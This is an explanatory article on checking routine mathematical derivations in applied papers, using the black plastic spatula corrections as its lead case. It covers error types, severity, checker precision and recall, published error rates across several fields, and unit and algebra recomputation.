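# Automated checking of routine mathematical derivations in applied scientific papers

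## What routine derivations are and how they go wrong

A derivation is a chain of mathematical steps from stated assumptions to a formula or a number. It is routine when it uses only standard methods and a trained person in the field could rework it. Papers in economics, biology, medicine and public policy rely on routine derivations such as unit conversions, equilibrium conditions, approximations and sample sizes. Referees seldom rework them. An audit is a systematic check of a paper's mathematics by a person, a program or both, and programs can now do much of this work.

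### The black plastic study

In the autumn of 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's *From e-waste to living space* (2024), a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods. The authors screened 203 products sold in the United States, including kitchen utensils, toys and hair accessories, and found retardants that had probably come from recycled electronics. They also estimated that a person cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one retardant, BDE-209. To give that number a scale they compared it with the reference dose of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a daily amount unlikely to carry a health risk. The reference dose for BDE-209 is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, so for an adult of 60 kilograms it comes to

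7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day.

The authors had 42,000. Against 42,000 the estimated intake is 83% of the limit, and against 420,000 it is 8%.

In *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) confirmed all of these figures and changed one sentence, replacing the claim that the intake "would approach" the reference dose with the claim that it "remains an order of magnitude lower". They added that the error "does not affect the overall conclusion of the paper". The journal published the notice on December 15, 2024, nineteen days after they submitted it. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the country's food safety regulator had also spotted the error and contacted the journal. By the time the notice appeared, the press had been telling people for weeks to throw out their spatulas. The episode later inspired the Black Spatula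 Project, an open effort to use language models to find errors in papers.

The 34,700 was also wrong. The authors had calculated it by applying a formula from a 2018 study of hot cooking oil to the levels they measured. When the multiplication error came out, Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* said the exposure estimate was still correct. Seven months later, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) reported in a second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* that they had misinterpreted the formula, and cut the estimate to 7,900 nanograms a day, about 2% of the reference dose. Many people had examined that paragraph closely in December, but correcting the multiplication did not show that the earlier step was right.

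### What mathematics applied papers contain

Most routine derivations are no harder than the following example. Economists often use the first-order condition, the requirement that the derivative of a quantity is zero at its maximum. Suppose a monopolist can sell *q* units at a price of *a* − *bq* each and pays *c* to make each one. Profit is (*a* − *bq*)*q* − *cq*. Setting its derivative to zero gives *a* − 2*bq* − *c* = 0, so output is (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*) and the price is (*a* + *c*)/2.

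Biologists often calculate a steady state, the level at which a quantity stops changing. If a cell makes a protein at a constant rate *k* and breaks down a fraction γ of it per unit of time, the amount *x* changes at the rate *k* − γ*x*, which is zero when *x* = *k*/γ. If the cell makes 50 molecules per minute and breaks down a tenth of its stock per minute, the amount settles at 500 molecules.

A clinical trial needs a sample size. For a comparison of two averages the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

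*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²σ²/δ²,

where σ is the spread of the measurement between patients, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are constants fixed by the error rates the investigators will tolerate. Suppose blood pressure varies with a standard deviation of 10 units and a difference of 5 matters. At the conventional settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) the constants are 1.96 and 0.84, and *n* comes to 63.

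Policy papers contain many cost and exposure estimates, which are mostly products of a few factors. The corrected calculation by Liu and colleagues is typical: 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117 = 7,897.5 nanograms a day. The 250,000 is the median concentration in the contaminated utensils, in nanograms per gram of plastic, and the 0.117 is the share that passes into the oil. The 0.27 must therefore be in grams a day for the result to be in nanograms a day. Working out the unit of a constant given without one is often the quickest way to check such a calculation.

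### Kinds of error

Slips of arithmetic leave the method intact and get the number wrong, as with 42,000 for 420,000. A misplaced decimal point in a printed constant does the same damage. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, rebuilt 455 published models of biological processes and list this among the common faults they could repair by hand, with 0.01 printed for 0.001 as their example. (How often such faults occur is a separate matter, with its own measurements.)

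Algebra and sign errors make the formula itself wrong. Tiwari and colleagues found production terms with a minus sign and equations missing a production or depletion term. In the protein example, a wrong sign on *k* gives a negative number of molecules, which anybody would notice. Other algebraic errors give a plausible answer. Without its leading 2, the sample-size formula gives 32 patients per group, an ordinary number for a trial, but the chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to about 52%.

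Unit errors come from a missing or wrong conversion. If the protein's loss rate is given as 6 per hour and its production as 50 per minute, dividing one by the other gives about 8 molecules when the answer is 500. One published model of the heart's atrioventricular node, which relays the beat from the upper to the lower chambers, contains this kind of error and most of the others. Schölzel, Blesius and colleagues (2021) needed more than four months to reproduce it, as they describe in *Countering reproducibility issues in mathematical models with software engineering techniques*. They found sign errors in three of its equations and a constant of 0.1266 that should have been 0.01266. Several rates were in milliseconds although the model ran in seconds, so they were off by a factor of a thousand. A model with 85 parameters leaves many opportunities for mistakes, and they did not think the original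 authors were careless.

A missing condition is harder to see because every line on the page may be right. The monopolist's output formula holds only if *a* is greater than *c*. Otherwise it gives a negative quantity, when the correct output is zero. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test suite for proofs written by language models, has a category for arguments that omit a necessary case or boundary condition. In a minor example from the heart model, two equations, as printed, are undefined at certain points, although they approach a value from either side. The article doesn't say how to handle these points, so anyone who programs the equations has to decide.

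Sometimes the printed equation and the code that produced the results disagree. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, studied such mismatches, mostly in computer science. They distinguish code that does something different from the text, code with an important component the text omits, and text describing a step the code lacks. They attribute the mismatches to different people writing the paper and the program, simplification of the text for readability, and late code changes that never reach the manuscript. They exclude plain bugs from their definition, but an auditor of an applied paper should probably include them, because a bug also means that the printed number did not come from the printed equation. The heart model takes its calcium parameters from an earlier paper, which gives one calcium release rate as 5,000 per second, but the model's code uses 1,500 or 1,805.6, depending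 on the type of cell. Schölzel and colleagues judged that this undocumented change had a large effect on the simulations.

Finally, an author can derive a result correctly but claim more than it supports. The monopolist's price was (*a* + *c*)/2, so a tax of one dollar per unit raises the price by fifty cents. It does not follow that monopolists pass on half of any tax, because the derivation assumed that demand falls in a straight line as price rises. If instead every 1% rise in price loses the firm 2% of its sales, the best price is 2*c* and the same tax raises it by two dollars. Reworking the algebra will not expose this error, so the auditor has to check the conclusion against the assumptions.

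### Errors that correct algebra cannot reveal

Errors in a derivation are different from wrong modelling assumptions. A derivation shows what follows if the assumptions hold, and it can be correct even when they do not. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems for language models, makes a useful distinction by putting wrong framing of the problem "before any equation applies" in one category and errors of formula, unit, sign and calculation in others.

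The black plastic paper shows why an auditor needs the distinction. Its transfer rate came from an experiment in which pieces of plastic sat in olive oil at 160 °C for 15 minutes. In McGill University's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, Joe Schwarcz objected that this is hardly how anyone uses a spatula, and that people do not swallow all the oil they fry with. He may well be right, but checking the arithmetic would not settle it. The choice of samples is similar. For the corrected estimate, Liu and colleagues took the median over four of the nine kitchen utensils they had analysed, leaving out two peelers, which do not touch hot oil, and three utensils with too little BDE-209 to quantify. They describe the result as a worst case for someone cooking with a contaminated utensil. An estimate for a typical utensil would have to include those three, and would be lower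 with equally correct arithmetic.

The misread formula that produced the 34,700 doesn't fit neatly into either group. It was a plain mistake with a right answer, but a checker with only the 2024 paper could have redone the multiplication and found no error. Finding the mistake required reading the 2018 study, so a checker should record which inputs it traced to their source and which it accepted without checking.

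### Severity

Severity is how much of a paper's claim must change once someone repairs the error. It has little to do with the size of the slip. Schölzel and colleagues found large inconsistencies in the heart model's starting values, but they expected no effect on the results because the simulation reaches the same steady state within about twenty seconds from any starting values. The missing 2 in the sample-size formula is a much smaller slip, but it could ruin a trial.

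Severity also depends on which claim the error is judged against, so a severity rating is of little use unless the auditor writes that claim down. Authors are not neutral judges of which claim matters. The multiplication error in the black plastic study does not affect the claim that banned flame retardants turn up in kitchen goods, but it invalidates the claim that cooks take in nearly the maximum safe dose. Toxic-Free Future's *update study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025), a statement from the advocacy group that employs two of the three authors, focuses on the first claim and points out that the comparison with the reference dose was absent from the abstract and the conclusion. *how did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, called the wording of the correction "minimizing". The group's defence works for the first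 correction but less well for the second, because the abstract included the 34,700 figure and said that it exceeded estimates of intake from dust and diet.

Raters differ even when they have a written rule. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a language-model checker over published papers in artificial intelligence. They called a mistake "substantive" if it could change some results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. Wrong cross-references and harmless typos did not count. Of 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked by both. Their rule is also broader than severity as the term is used here. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, and both the checker and the reviewer rated that substantive because it could mislead readers,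 whether or not any result depended on it.

### Counting what a checker gets right

A flag is a checker's report that a particular step or number is wrong, and a clean report is its statement that it found no error. Suppose, as an invented example, that a checker goes through 100 steps, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Step is wrong | Step is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 6 | 2 | 8 |
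| Checker passes it | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 2 flags on correct steps are false positives, and the 4 wrong steps that the checker passed are false negatives. Recall is the share of errors that the checker finds, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, here 6 of 8, or 75%. People who run an audit notice low precision immediately because they spend time checking false positives. Low recall is more dangerous because it creates no extra work that would alert them to it.

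The share of steps judged correctly is a poor substitute for recall or precision. It is 94% in the table, but a program that passed every step without checking any would score 90%. Recall and precision also don't measure severity. If four of the ten errors are missed, recall is 60% even if one of those four overturns the paper's conclusion.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall, since it only requires an expert to check the flags. Measuring recall requires knowing every error in the paper, including those nobody has found. Bianchi and colleagues used the usual workaround of inserting mistakes into copies of their own papers and counting how many the checker caught. This measures recall on the mistakes people think of planting, which may differ from recall on the mistakes authors make.

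There are three main ways to check a routine derivation. The first is recomputation, which means redoing the calculations by hand, in a spreadsheet or with a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly). The second is to give the paper's text to a language model, which can return a list of suspected errors with reasons. The third is to use a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated premises. Someone must first translate the paper's definitions, claims and proofs into the proof assistant's language.

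## How often applied papers contain mathematical errors

Before language models could read papers, people counted mathematical errors by reworking published calculations by hand or with simple programs that each recompute one kind of number. The error rates they published range from under 1% to over 99%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as an error and what they divided by, so a rate means little without those details and a description of the sample. They checked things that are easier to check than derivations, such as whether a printed model reproduces its own graphs or whether a trial's sample size follows from its stated inputs. None of them reworked a random sample of derivations from applied papers.

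### Differential-equation models in biology

The European Bioinformatics Institute runs BioModels, a public database of mathematical models. Its curators take the equations from a published article, program them and try to reproduce the article's graphs, which takes about a week per model. Tiwari and colleagues reported the results for 455 models from 152 journals. All of the models consist of ordinary differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes, as in the protein example. A model passed if it reproduced at least one of the article's main simulation graphs in software other than the authors' own.

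| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced directly from the article | 233 | 51% |
| Reproduced after the curators repaired it | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with the authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Not reproduced, with an error in the equations | 36 | 8% |
| Not reproduced, with only values missing | 63 | 14% |
| Not reproduced, cause unknown | 70 | 15% |

Most of the repairs fixed signs, missing terms, decimal points or units, though some only filled in a missing starting value. The curators tried to contact authors about 90 models and received replies about 27.

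The sample is not random, because curators chose models according to funding, collaborations, their own interests and what authors sent in. Tiwari and colleagues think this makes the failure rate too low, because curators were less likely to take on a model that looked unreproducible. The test was also lenient, since reproducing one graph was enough to pass. Mistakes by the curators would make the rate too high, but probably not by much, since 29 of the 66 models (44%) that authors had submitted ready-made in a standard format also could not be reproduced directly.

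The 63 models that failed only for lack of values may be correct, so these results don't show that half of published biological models are wrong. Most of the 40 repaired models did contain errors, but they gave the published graph after a curator changed a sign or moved a decimal point. The authors' program therefore probably had the right version, and the error was introduced on the way from the program to the printed article. Such an error will mislead anyone who reuses the printed equation, but it doesn't affect the article's own results.

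A model's results can also be reproducible when its equations were derived wrongly, because the curators start from the printed equations and do not check how the authors got them. Suppose the protein has a half-life of 10 minutes. The loss rate is then ln 2/10, or 0.069 per minute, and at 50 new molecules per minute the amount settles at about 721. An author who takes the loss rate to be 1/10 will print and program 0.1, and publish a graph that levels off at 500. Anyone who programs the printed equation will get the same graph, so the model will count as reproducible even though the level it predicts is 31% too low.

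So the table gives only a rough idea of how often the equations are wrong. The curators identified an error in the equations of 36 models (8%) but couldn't fix it. Adding all the repaired models brings the total to 76 (17%). Some of the 70 unexplained failures probably belong in that total too, since Tiwari and colleagues suggest wrong equations as one possible cause.

Butterworth, Jardine and colleagues (2013), in *JSim, an open-source modeling system for data analysis*, made a far stronger claim. They wrote that BioModels and a second repository, CellML, together held about 1,000 curated models, and that the publications behind all but 5 had contained errors that needed correcting before the model would run properly. If that held for the 455 models that Tiwari and colleagues examined, about two would have reproduced directly, but 233 did. Butterworth and colleagues did not define an error,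 and different definitions may explain part of the gap. For example, a wrong number that affects none of the main graphs might count as an error under their claim but would not stop a model from passing Tiwari and colleagues' test. They also gave no source for their figure, so nobody can check how they arrived at it, and an auditor should not rely on it.

Neither figure carries over easily to other fields. A biological model may have dozens of constants, any of which could be misprinted. A typical derivation in economics has far fewer, so economics papers probably contain fewer misprints, but algebra errors could be either more or less common.

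### Statistical results in psychology and economics

Many papers report p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A program can recompute a p-value from two or three other numbers that authors print beside it. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* (Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues, 2014) quotes a published result with a test statistic of 0.54 and a p-value reported as "<.03", when the correct p-value is 0.47.

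Veldkamp and colleagues ran statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from reported test statistics, on 697 articles that six leading psychology journals published in 2012. It could read results in 430 of them. Of those, 63% had at least one p-value that disagreed with its test statistic, and 20.5% had at least one gross error, meaning that the correct p-value falls on the other side of 0.05. The researchers had expected fewer errors where a second person had worked on or checked the analysis, but they found no such link in the 210 articles for which they could match authors' answers about this to results.

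Economists usually report their results in tables that show an estimated effect, its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) and stars to mark significance. The ratio of the effect to its standard error must be at least about 1.65 to be significant even at the 10% level, the usual threshold in economics. If a table puts a star beside a ratio of 0.77, either the star or the numbers are wrong.

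Pütz and Bruns (2021), in *The (Non-)Significance of Reporting Errors in Economics*, looked for such mistakes in 30,993 tests from 370 articles in three of the field's most prestigious journals. They used a program to find errors and, unlike most people who do this, also checked how often the program was wrong. It flagged 635 tests. They contacted every affected article's authors and tried to rerun the analysis when they got no answer. This settled 416 flags, of which 256 were real errors, so the program's precision was about 62%. Most of the false positives came from small samples, for which the program used a slightly wrong threshold. After allowing for the flags they could not settle, Pütz and Bruns estimated that 35.8% of the articles contained an error, compared with the 50% they would have reported if they had trusted every flag.

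Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical reporting errors in economics*, extended the count to 578,132 tests using the program DORIS, which reads tables from the web versions of articles and corrects for small samples. They focused on errors that change whether a result is significant, which affect 0.46% of tests and 30.9% of articles. The share of articles falls to 14.9% when they count only tests likely to address an article's main hypotheses. Their paper *Automated Interpretation of Statistical Tables to Assess Reporting Errors* gives the counts behind the 14.9% (547 of 3,677 articles) and defines the main tests as those in the first three rows of an article's main tables.

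All three percentages describe the same articles, which average 154 tests each. If each test had an independent 0.46% chance of being wrong, about half of the articles would contain an error (1 − 0.9954¹⁵⁴ ≈ 0.51). The actual share is 31%, so the errors must be concentrated in fewer articles. The 15% figure is probably the right starting point for judging whether the headline result of an economics paper is safe.

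The table below gives the share of articles affected. The table includes *Reporting errors and biases in published empirical findings* (Bruns, Asanov and colleagues, 2019), which covers innovation research. It also includes the largest count in psychology, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), which applies statcheck to more than 250,000 p-values.

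| Sample | Source | Any inconsistency | One that changes significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 8 journals, 1985–2013 | Nuijten and colleagues | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| Psychology, 6 journals, 2012 | Veldkamp and colleagues | 63% | 20.5% |
| Economics, 3 journals, 2005–2011 | Pütz and Bruns | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| Economics, 31 journals, 1998–2016 | Bruns and colleagues | – | 30.9% |
| Innovation research, 1 journal | Bruns, Asanov and colleagues | 45% | 25% |

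The denominator in every row includes only the articles that the program or the researchers could read. Economics has a higher figure than psychology in the last column only because its articles contain more tests. The articles that Veldkamp and colleagues could read had 19 results each on average, about an eighth as many as the economics articles. Nuijten and colleagues found significance-changing errors in 1.4% of individual results, three times the rate that DORIS found in economics.

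DORIS itself misread 1.2% of a sample of 3,068 tests, for instance by taking a test statistic for a standard error. That is more than twice the 0.46% error rate it was measuring. Bruns and colleagues removed implausible readings before counting errors, which should have caught many of these cases, but the 0.46% is still less certain than the size of the sample suggests.

In both economics studies, errors more often made results look significant when they weren't than the reverse, possibly because authors are less inclined to double-check results they hoped for. Bruns and colleagues found some indication that overstated significance is more common in the top five journals. Outside the main tests, the error rate was 0.2 percentage points lower in journals that require authors to share data and code, though this estimate is imprecise.

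These rates are weak evidence of how often derivations are wrong. When Pütz and Bruns asked authors what had gone wrong, most said that correct results had been miscopied by hand from statistical software into a word processor. DORIS also skips the articles with the most mathematics. Bruns and colleagues downloaded 25,583 articles, and DORIS found usable tests in 4,613. About 21% of the downloaded articles had no tables, and the researchers give theoretical papers as an example. Measuring how often proofs in economic theory are wrong would require reworking them.

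Another check tests whether reported averages are possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number answer, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a printed average of 3.47 is impossible. *The GRIM test* (2016) applied this idea to 260 psychology articles. Only 71 had suitable data, and 36 of those appeared to contain at least one impossible average. That is about half of the articles tested and 14% of those collected, but the test could not be applied to the other 189. Outside psychology, the samples are tiny. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review of drug experiments on rats and mice, found possible inconsistencies in 7 of 11 studies. Excluding all seven did not materially change the pooled results.

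### Sample sizes in clinical trials

Recalculating a trial's sample size comes closer to checking a derivation, because the calculation applies a formula to stated assumptions to get a number. Tulka, Knippschild and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of statistical sample size calculations in publications of trials*, tried this on 113 trials of treatments for three eye diseases. Only 48 articles described a sample-size calculation, and 24 gave all the inputs. The published number was within 5% of the recalculated one for 11 of those 24, and off by more than 10% for 12.

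Half is a high rate, but with only 24 trials the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%. The errors skewed toward planning too few patients. A quarter of the trials fell short of the recalculated number by 19% or more, and the worst planned for 57 patients when its own inputs required 827. Tulka and colleagues' paper also contains errors. It gives the worst shortfall as 93.55%, but 57 against 827 is a shortfall of 93.1%, and its abstract swaps the percentages for glaucoma and cataract.

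Larger samples give a lower error rate. Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues (2009), in *Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 215 trials from six high-impact medical journals. They could recalculate the sample size for 157 trials, and in 47 of these (30%) the reported size was off by more than 10%. Tulka and colleagues summarise two reviews of anaesthesiology trials that found similar rates, 30% and 29%. They also describe a broader sample of trials published in December 2014, in which the errors were smaller. The typical difference was zero, and half of the trials were between 4.6% too low and 3% too high.

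A difference of more than 10% is not always an error. The figure of 63 patients per group for the blood-pressure trial assumed a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. A one-sided test at the same 5% level replaces the constant 1.96 with 1.645 and gives 50. If the article doesn't mention that the test is one-sided, a reader who recalculates the sample size will get 63 and record a shortfall of 21%. An investigator who expects a tenth of the patients to drop out will recruit 70, and if the article leaves that out, the reader will record an excess of 11%. Such omissions are common. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, found that 19 of 44 published trials did not state whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. The 30% is therefore best read as the share of calculations that a reader cannot reproduce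 from the article, and the share with wrong arithmetic must be somewhat lower. However, neither omission could account for the difference between 827 and 57, and Tulka and colleagues could not explain the largest differences they found.

Jansen and colleagues also studied the stage before a trial starts, examining 50 protocols that one Dutch ethics committee had approved. The committee had made 13 comments on sample-size calculations, 5 of them about calculation errors. Judging by the changes that followed, those errors were in four trials, or 8%. One of the four needed three rounds of correction, in which its sample size went up by 30%, down by 42% and up again by 14%. The 8% is a minimum, because half of the approved protocols lacked information needed for a full recalculation.

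These trials were too small mainly because the investigators assumed too large an effect, not because of arithmetic errors. In 40 of the 50 trials, the assumed effect was larger than the one observed. The typical assumed effect was 0.60 standard deviations, and the typical observed effect was 0.43. The required number of patients is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the effect size, so detecting the smaller effect takes almost twice as many patients. Recalculation can't detect this problem because the formula is correct and only the assumption is wrong.

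### Models and reviews used for policy

Some models that inform policy get a thorough outside check. Drug companies that want England's public health service to pay for a new treatment submit a cost-effectiveness model to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and an independent group of academics examines it. Two studies have used the records of these appraisals to look for technical errors in the models. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) studied 41 appraisals. *Technical errors in cost effectiveness models* searched the published guidance from 102 appraisals and included an appraisal only if the academics had identified an error and the committee had noted it.

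Records like these provide useful examples but are a poor basis for estimating a general error rate, because they contain only the errors that a reviewer found and thought worth writing down. They also concern models from companies with a large financial interest in the results. A typical policy paper has different authors and incentives, and rarely gets a comparable check.

*Technical errors in cost effectiveness models* also repeats a common claim that approximately 90% of spreadsheets contain errors. Even if that is true, a spreadsheet may have thousands of cells, and one error is enough for it to be counted, just as one wrong star is enough for an economics article. The figure doesn't show how many spreadsheets produce a wrong answer. Chilcott, Tappenden and colleagues (2010), in *Avoiding and identifying errors in health technology assessment models*, focused more on causes, attributing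 errors in such models to "a complex network of cognitive breakdowns". They argued that the people who will use a model should not leave its validation to outsiders.

One small count covers documents that policymakers read directly, the Campbell Collaboration's systematic reviews of research on social programmes. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* reports the results of running statcheck on 24 of these reviews. Ten contained an inconsistent p-value, and two contained one gross error each, out of 150 results across all the reviews. The share of reviews with a gross error is somewhat lower than the share of articles in psychology, but with only two cases the difference could easily be chance.

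None of these studies measures how often the unit conversions, cost sums and exposure estimates in policy papers are wrong. An auditor who needs an error rate for these calculations has to use one from another field and should say so.

### What correction notices count

Correction notices are public and easy to search, but a notice appears only after somebody has found the error, reported it and persuaded the authors or the journal to act. In the survey by Pütz and Bruns, authors confirmed 178 of the flagged tests as errors, and another 6 flags were dropped because the journal had already published an erratum. On those figures, about 3% of the errors had received a notice. The sample covers one kind of small error in three journals, and a mistake that overturned a paper would presumably be more likely to receive a notice.

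Correction notices also cover very different kinds of errors. Lerch and Servedio (2025) reported that an equation in their model of how predators affect the evolution of mating displays had an incorrect numerator. The code had the correct version, so the results did not change. Power, Watson and colleagues (2016) removed a stray plus sign from an equation in their paper on learning in ecosystems and corrected an email address in the same notice.

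"The natural selection of bad science" (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) described its model correctly, but its program contained an error. The paper simulates a population of laboratories that compete for success and pass on their habits, including how often they repeat earlier studies. One line of the program used the starting value of this rate for every laboratory instead of the laboratory's own. As a result, the rate could drift from one generation to the next but had no effect on which laboratories did well, so one section of the results and its graph did not come from the model in the paper. Smaldino and McElreath published a correction in 2023. A new version of the program, written in another language, gave results that did not change the paper's conclusions.

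A tally of corrections would count each of these papers once, but they pose different problems for an audit. A checker who reworks the algebra in the paper by Lerch and Servedio has a fair chance of finding the bad numerator, a real but low-severity error. The same check would miss the error in the paper by Smaldino and McElreath, because the text describes the replication rate correctly and the mistake is in the code. Rerunning that code would just reproduce the published graph. To find the error, a checker has to compare the code with the text, or write a new program from the text and see whether the results agree.

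The BioModels curators do the second of these. They would catch the error by Smaldino and McElreath as a failed reproduction, and the error by Lerch and Servedio probably as a model that needed a repair. Both would count toward the 49% that did not reproduce directly, although only one error affected any results.

### The rate for derivations

Most of the errors in these counts arose when authors copied a correct result onto the page. The sample-size studies are an exception, and suggest that somewhat fewer than 30% of calculations with complete inputs are wrong by more than a tenth. That figure comes from medicine and covers one short formula, which investigators often calculate with software. The rate could be higher for derivations that authors build themselves, which have more steps and no standard software. It could also be lower, because an economist who derives an equilibrium condition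 has usually spent months on it, while a sample size is often a formality for ethical approval. A second reference point is the 8% to 17% of biological models with faulty printed equations. This figure includes misprints as well as wrong derivations, but leaves out any wrong derivation that the authors programmed exactly as printed.

These studies provide no error rate for equilibrium conditions, approximations or cost estimates in economics and policy. Valdez, Vorland and colleagues (2020), in *Improving open and rigorous science*, describe a workshop at which specialists in research methods listed the prevalence and impact of errors in scientific papers among ten questions that still needed research. They expected this question to be hard to answer, partly because fields use different names for the same mistakes and partly because judging an error's impact is largely subjective.

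An auditor can still work with a range of error rates. Suppose a checker reports no errors in 50 applied papers. If 8% of such papers contain an error, a checker that misses nothing would have a 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%, chance of producing this result, so the auditor should suspect that the checker is missing errors. If only 1% contain an error, the chance is 61% and the result is unremarkable.

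## Checking units, algebra and numbers by recomputation

An auditor can recompute a routine derivation with free software, in five steps:

1. Extract the equations, the assumptions and the range of each parameter from the paper.
2. Check the units.
3. Check with a computer algebra system that the expressions the paper equates are equal.
4. Evaluate both sides at random values that the assumptions allow.
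5. Recompute the printed numbers.

A standard model from ecology can serve as an example throughout. Each predator adds to its population at the rate

*eaN*/(1 + *ahN*) − *m*,

where *N* is the density of prey, *a* is the area a predator searches per day, *h* is the time it spends on each prey animal, *e* is the number of new predators per prey animal eaten, and *m* is the death rate. The population is steady when this rate is zero. Multiplying by 1 + *ahN* gives *eaN* = *m* + *mahN*, so the steady prey density is

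*N*\* = *m*/(*a*(*e* − *mh*)).

With *a* = 0.1, *h* = 0.5, *e* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.2, this is 6.67.

A paper might get this result wrong in one of three ways. It might flip the sign and print *m*/(*a*(*e* + *mh*)), which gives 4, or drop the *a* and print *m*/(*e* − *mh*), which gives 0.67. Or it might print the right formula but omit the condition *e* > *mh*. A predator that spends *h* days on each prey animal can eat at most 1/*h* of them a day, so it produces at most *e*/*h* young a day, here 0.8. If the death rate *m* is higher than that, no amount of prey will sustain the population, and the formula gives a negative prey density (−100 when *m* = 1).

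### Extracting the mathematics

The auditor needs a list of the equations, every condition, and the meaning, unit and range of every symbol. Conditions often appear only in the prose around an equation, so a program that collects only displayed formulas will miss them. If the paper doesn't state a symbol's range, the auditor has to work it out. Here all four parameters are positive, and so is *N*\*, because it is a density.

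Most papers come as PDF files, which store the position of each character but not the structure of a formula. To test programs that turn such files into text, Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, generated 100 pages containing 2,052 formulas from Wikipedia. They ran 21 programs on the pages and had a language model grade each extracted formula from 0 to 10. The average scores ranged from 5.70, for GROBID, a common tool for processing scientific papers, to 9.76. An average of 9.76 could mean that one formula in 40 was completely wrong and the rest were perfect, or that many had small faults. Horn and Keuper found that even the best programs occasionally make severe errors, and the test pages were cleaner than a scanned article.

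Lost symbols are a particular danger when a program converts a paper to text. Nuijten and colleagues found that some publishers print signs such as "<" and "=" as small images, which disappear in the conversion. If the minus sign in *e* − *mh* disappeared in the same way, a program would read the product *emh* and calculate a steady density of 50, and the auditor would flag an error that isn't in the paper.

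A program can also read a symbol correctly but give it the wrong meaning. Many programs would take the *e* in the predator formula for the base of natural logarithms, 2.718, which makes *N*\* 0.76. If the program makes the same mistake in the growth rate, the algebra is still consistent, and only a comparison with the printed 6.67 reveals the error.

Conversions cause errors when two parts of a system both handle them. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads values off published physics graphs. One paper's graph showed the square of the quantity the system needed. Sometimes both the model and the next program took the square root, and sometimes neither did, so correct readings ended up wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. The developers now require the model to return values exactly as plotted,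 and the next program converts them once. The error on that paper fell to about 10%. An audit can likewise copy values exactly as published before converting them.

Extracting formulas from a paper's LaTeX source or web version, where available, is usually safer than extracting them from the PDF. In either case, somebody should compare the extracted formulas with the printed page. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, an AI reviewer that adds the tools in this section to language models. It uses one company's model to extract the equations and another company's model to check the transcription.

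### Units

Both sides of a valid equation have the same units, and so do any two terms that it adds or subtracts. In the example, *N* can be measured in prey per square metre, *a* in square metres per day, *h* in days per prey, *e* in predators per prey and *m* per day. If predators are counted as a pure number, *e* and *mh* are both "per prey", so the subtraction is allowed. Dividing *m* by *a*(*e* − *mh*) then gives prey per square metre, the same units as *N*.

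Without the *a*, the formula gives prey per day, which isn't a density, so the unit check catches this error. It misses the flipped sign, because adding two quantities gives the same unit as subtracting them. It also misses the omitted condition, since −100 prey per square metre has the right unit.

Giving every countable thing its own unit can help the auditor catch errors. With prey as a unit, the formula with the lost minus sign comes out in prey squared per square metre, which is wrong. If the auditor instead treats prey as a pure number, the formula comes out "per square metre" and passes the check.

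*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026), a paper on physics teaching, describes agreement of units as necessary but not sufficient, because checking units does not detect errors in pure numbers such as 4π. It would also not detect the missing 2 in the sample-size formula or the use of 42,000 for 420,000 in the black plastic study.

*Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) describes a program that goes through the sums in a physical equation and stops with an error if two terms have different dimensions. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or time, while a unit is a particular measure of it. In one example, the sum is consistent only if the constant κ is the inverse of a length, so the check can also recover a dimension that an author left out. But milliseconds and seconds have the same dimension, so a program that compares only dimensions would miss the rates in the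 heart model that were off by a factor of a thousand. Catching those errors requires software that stores the unit with each number, such as the Python library pint, and the paper must state its units.

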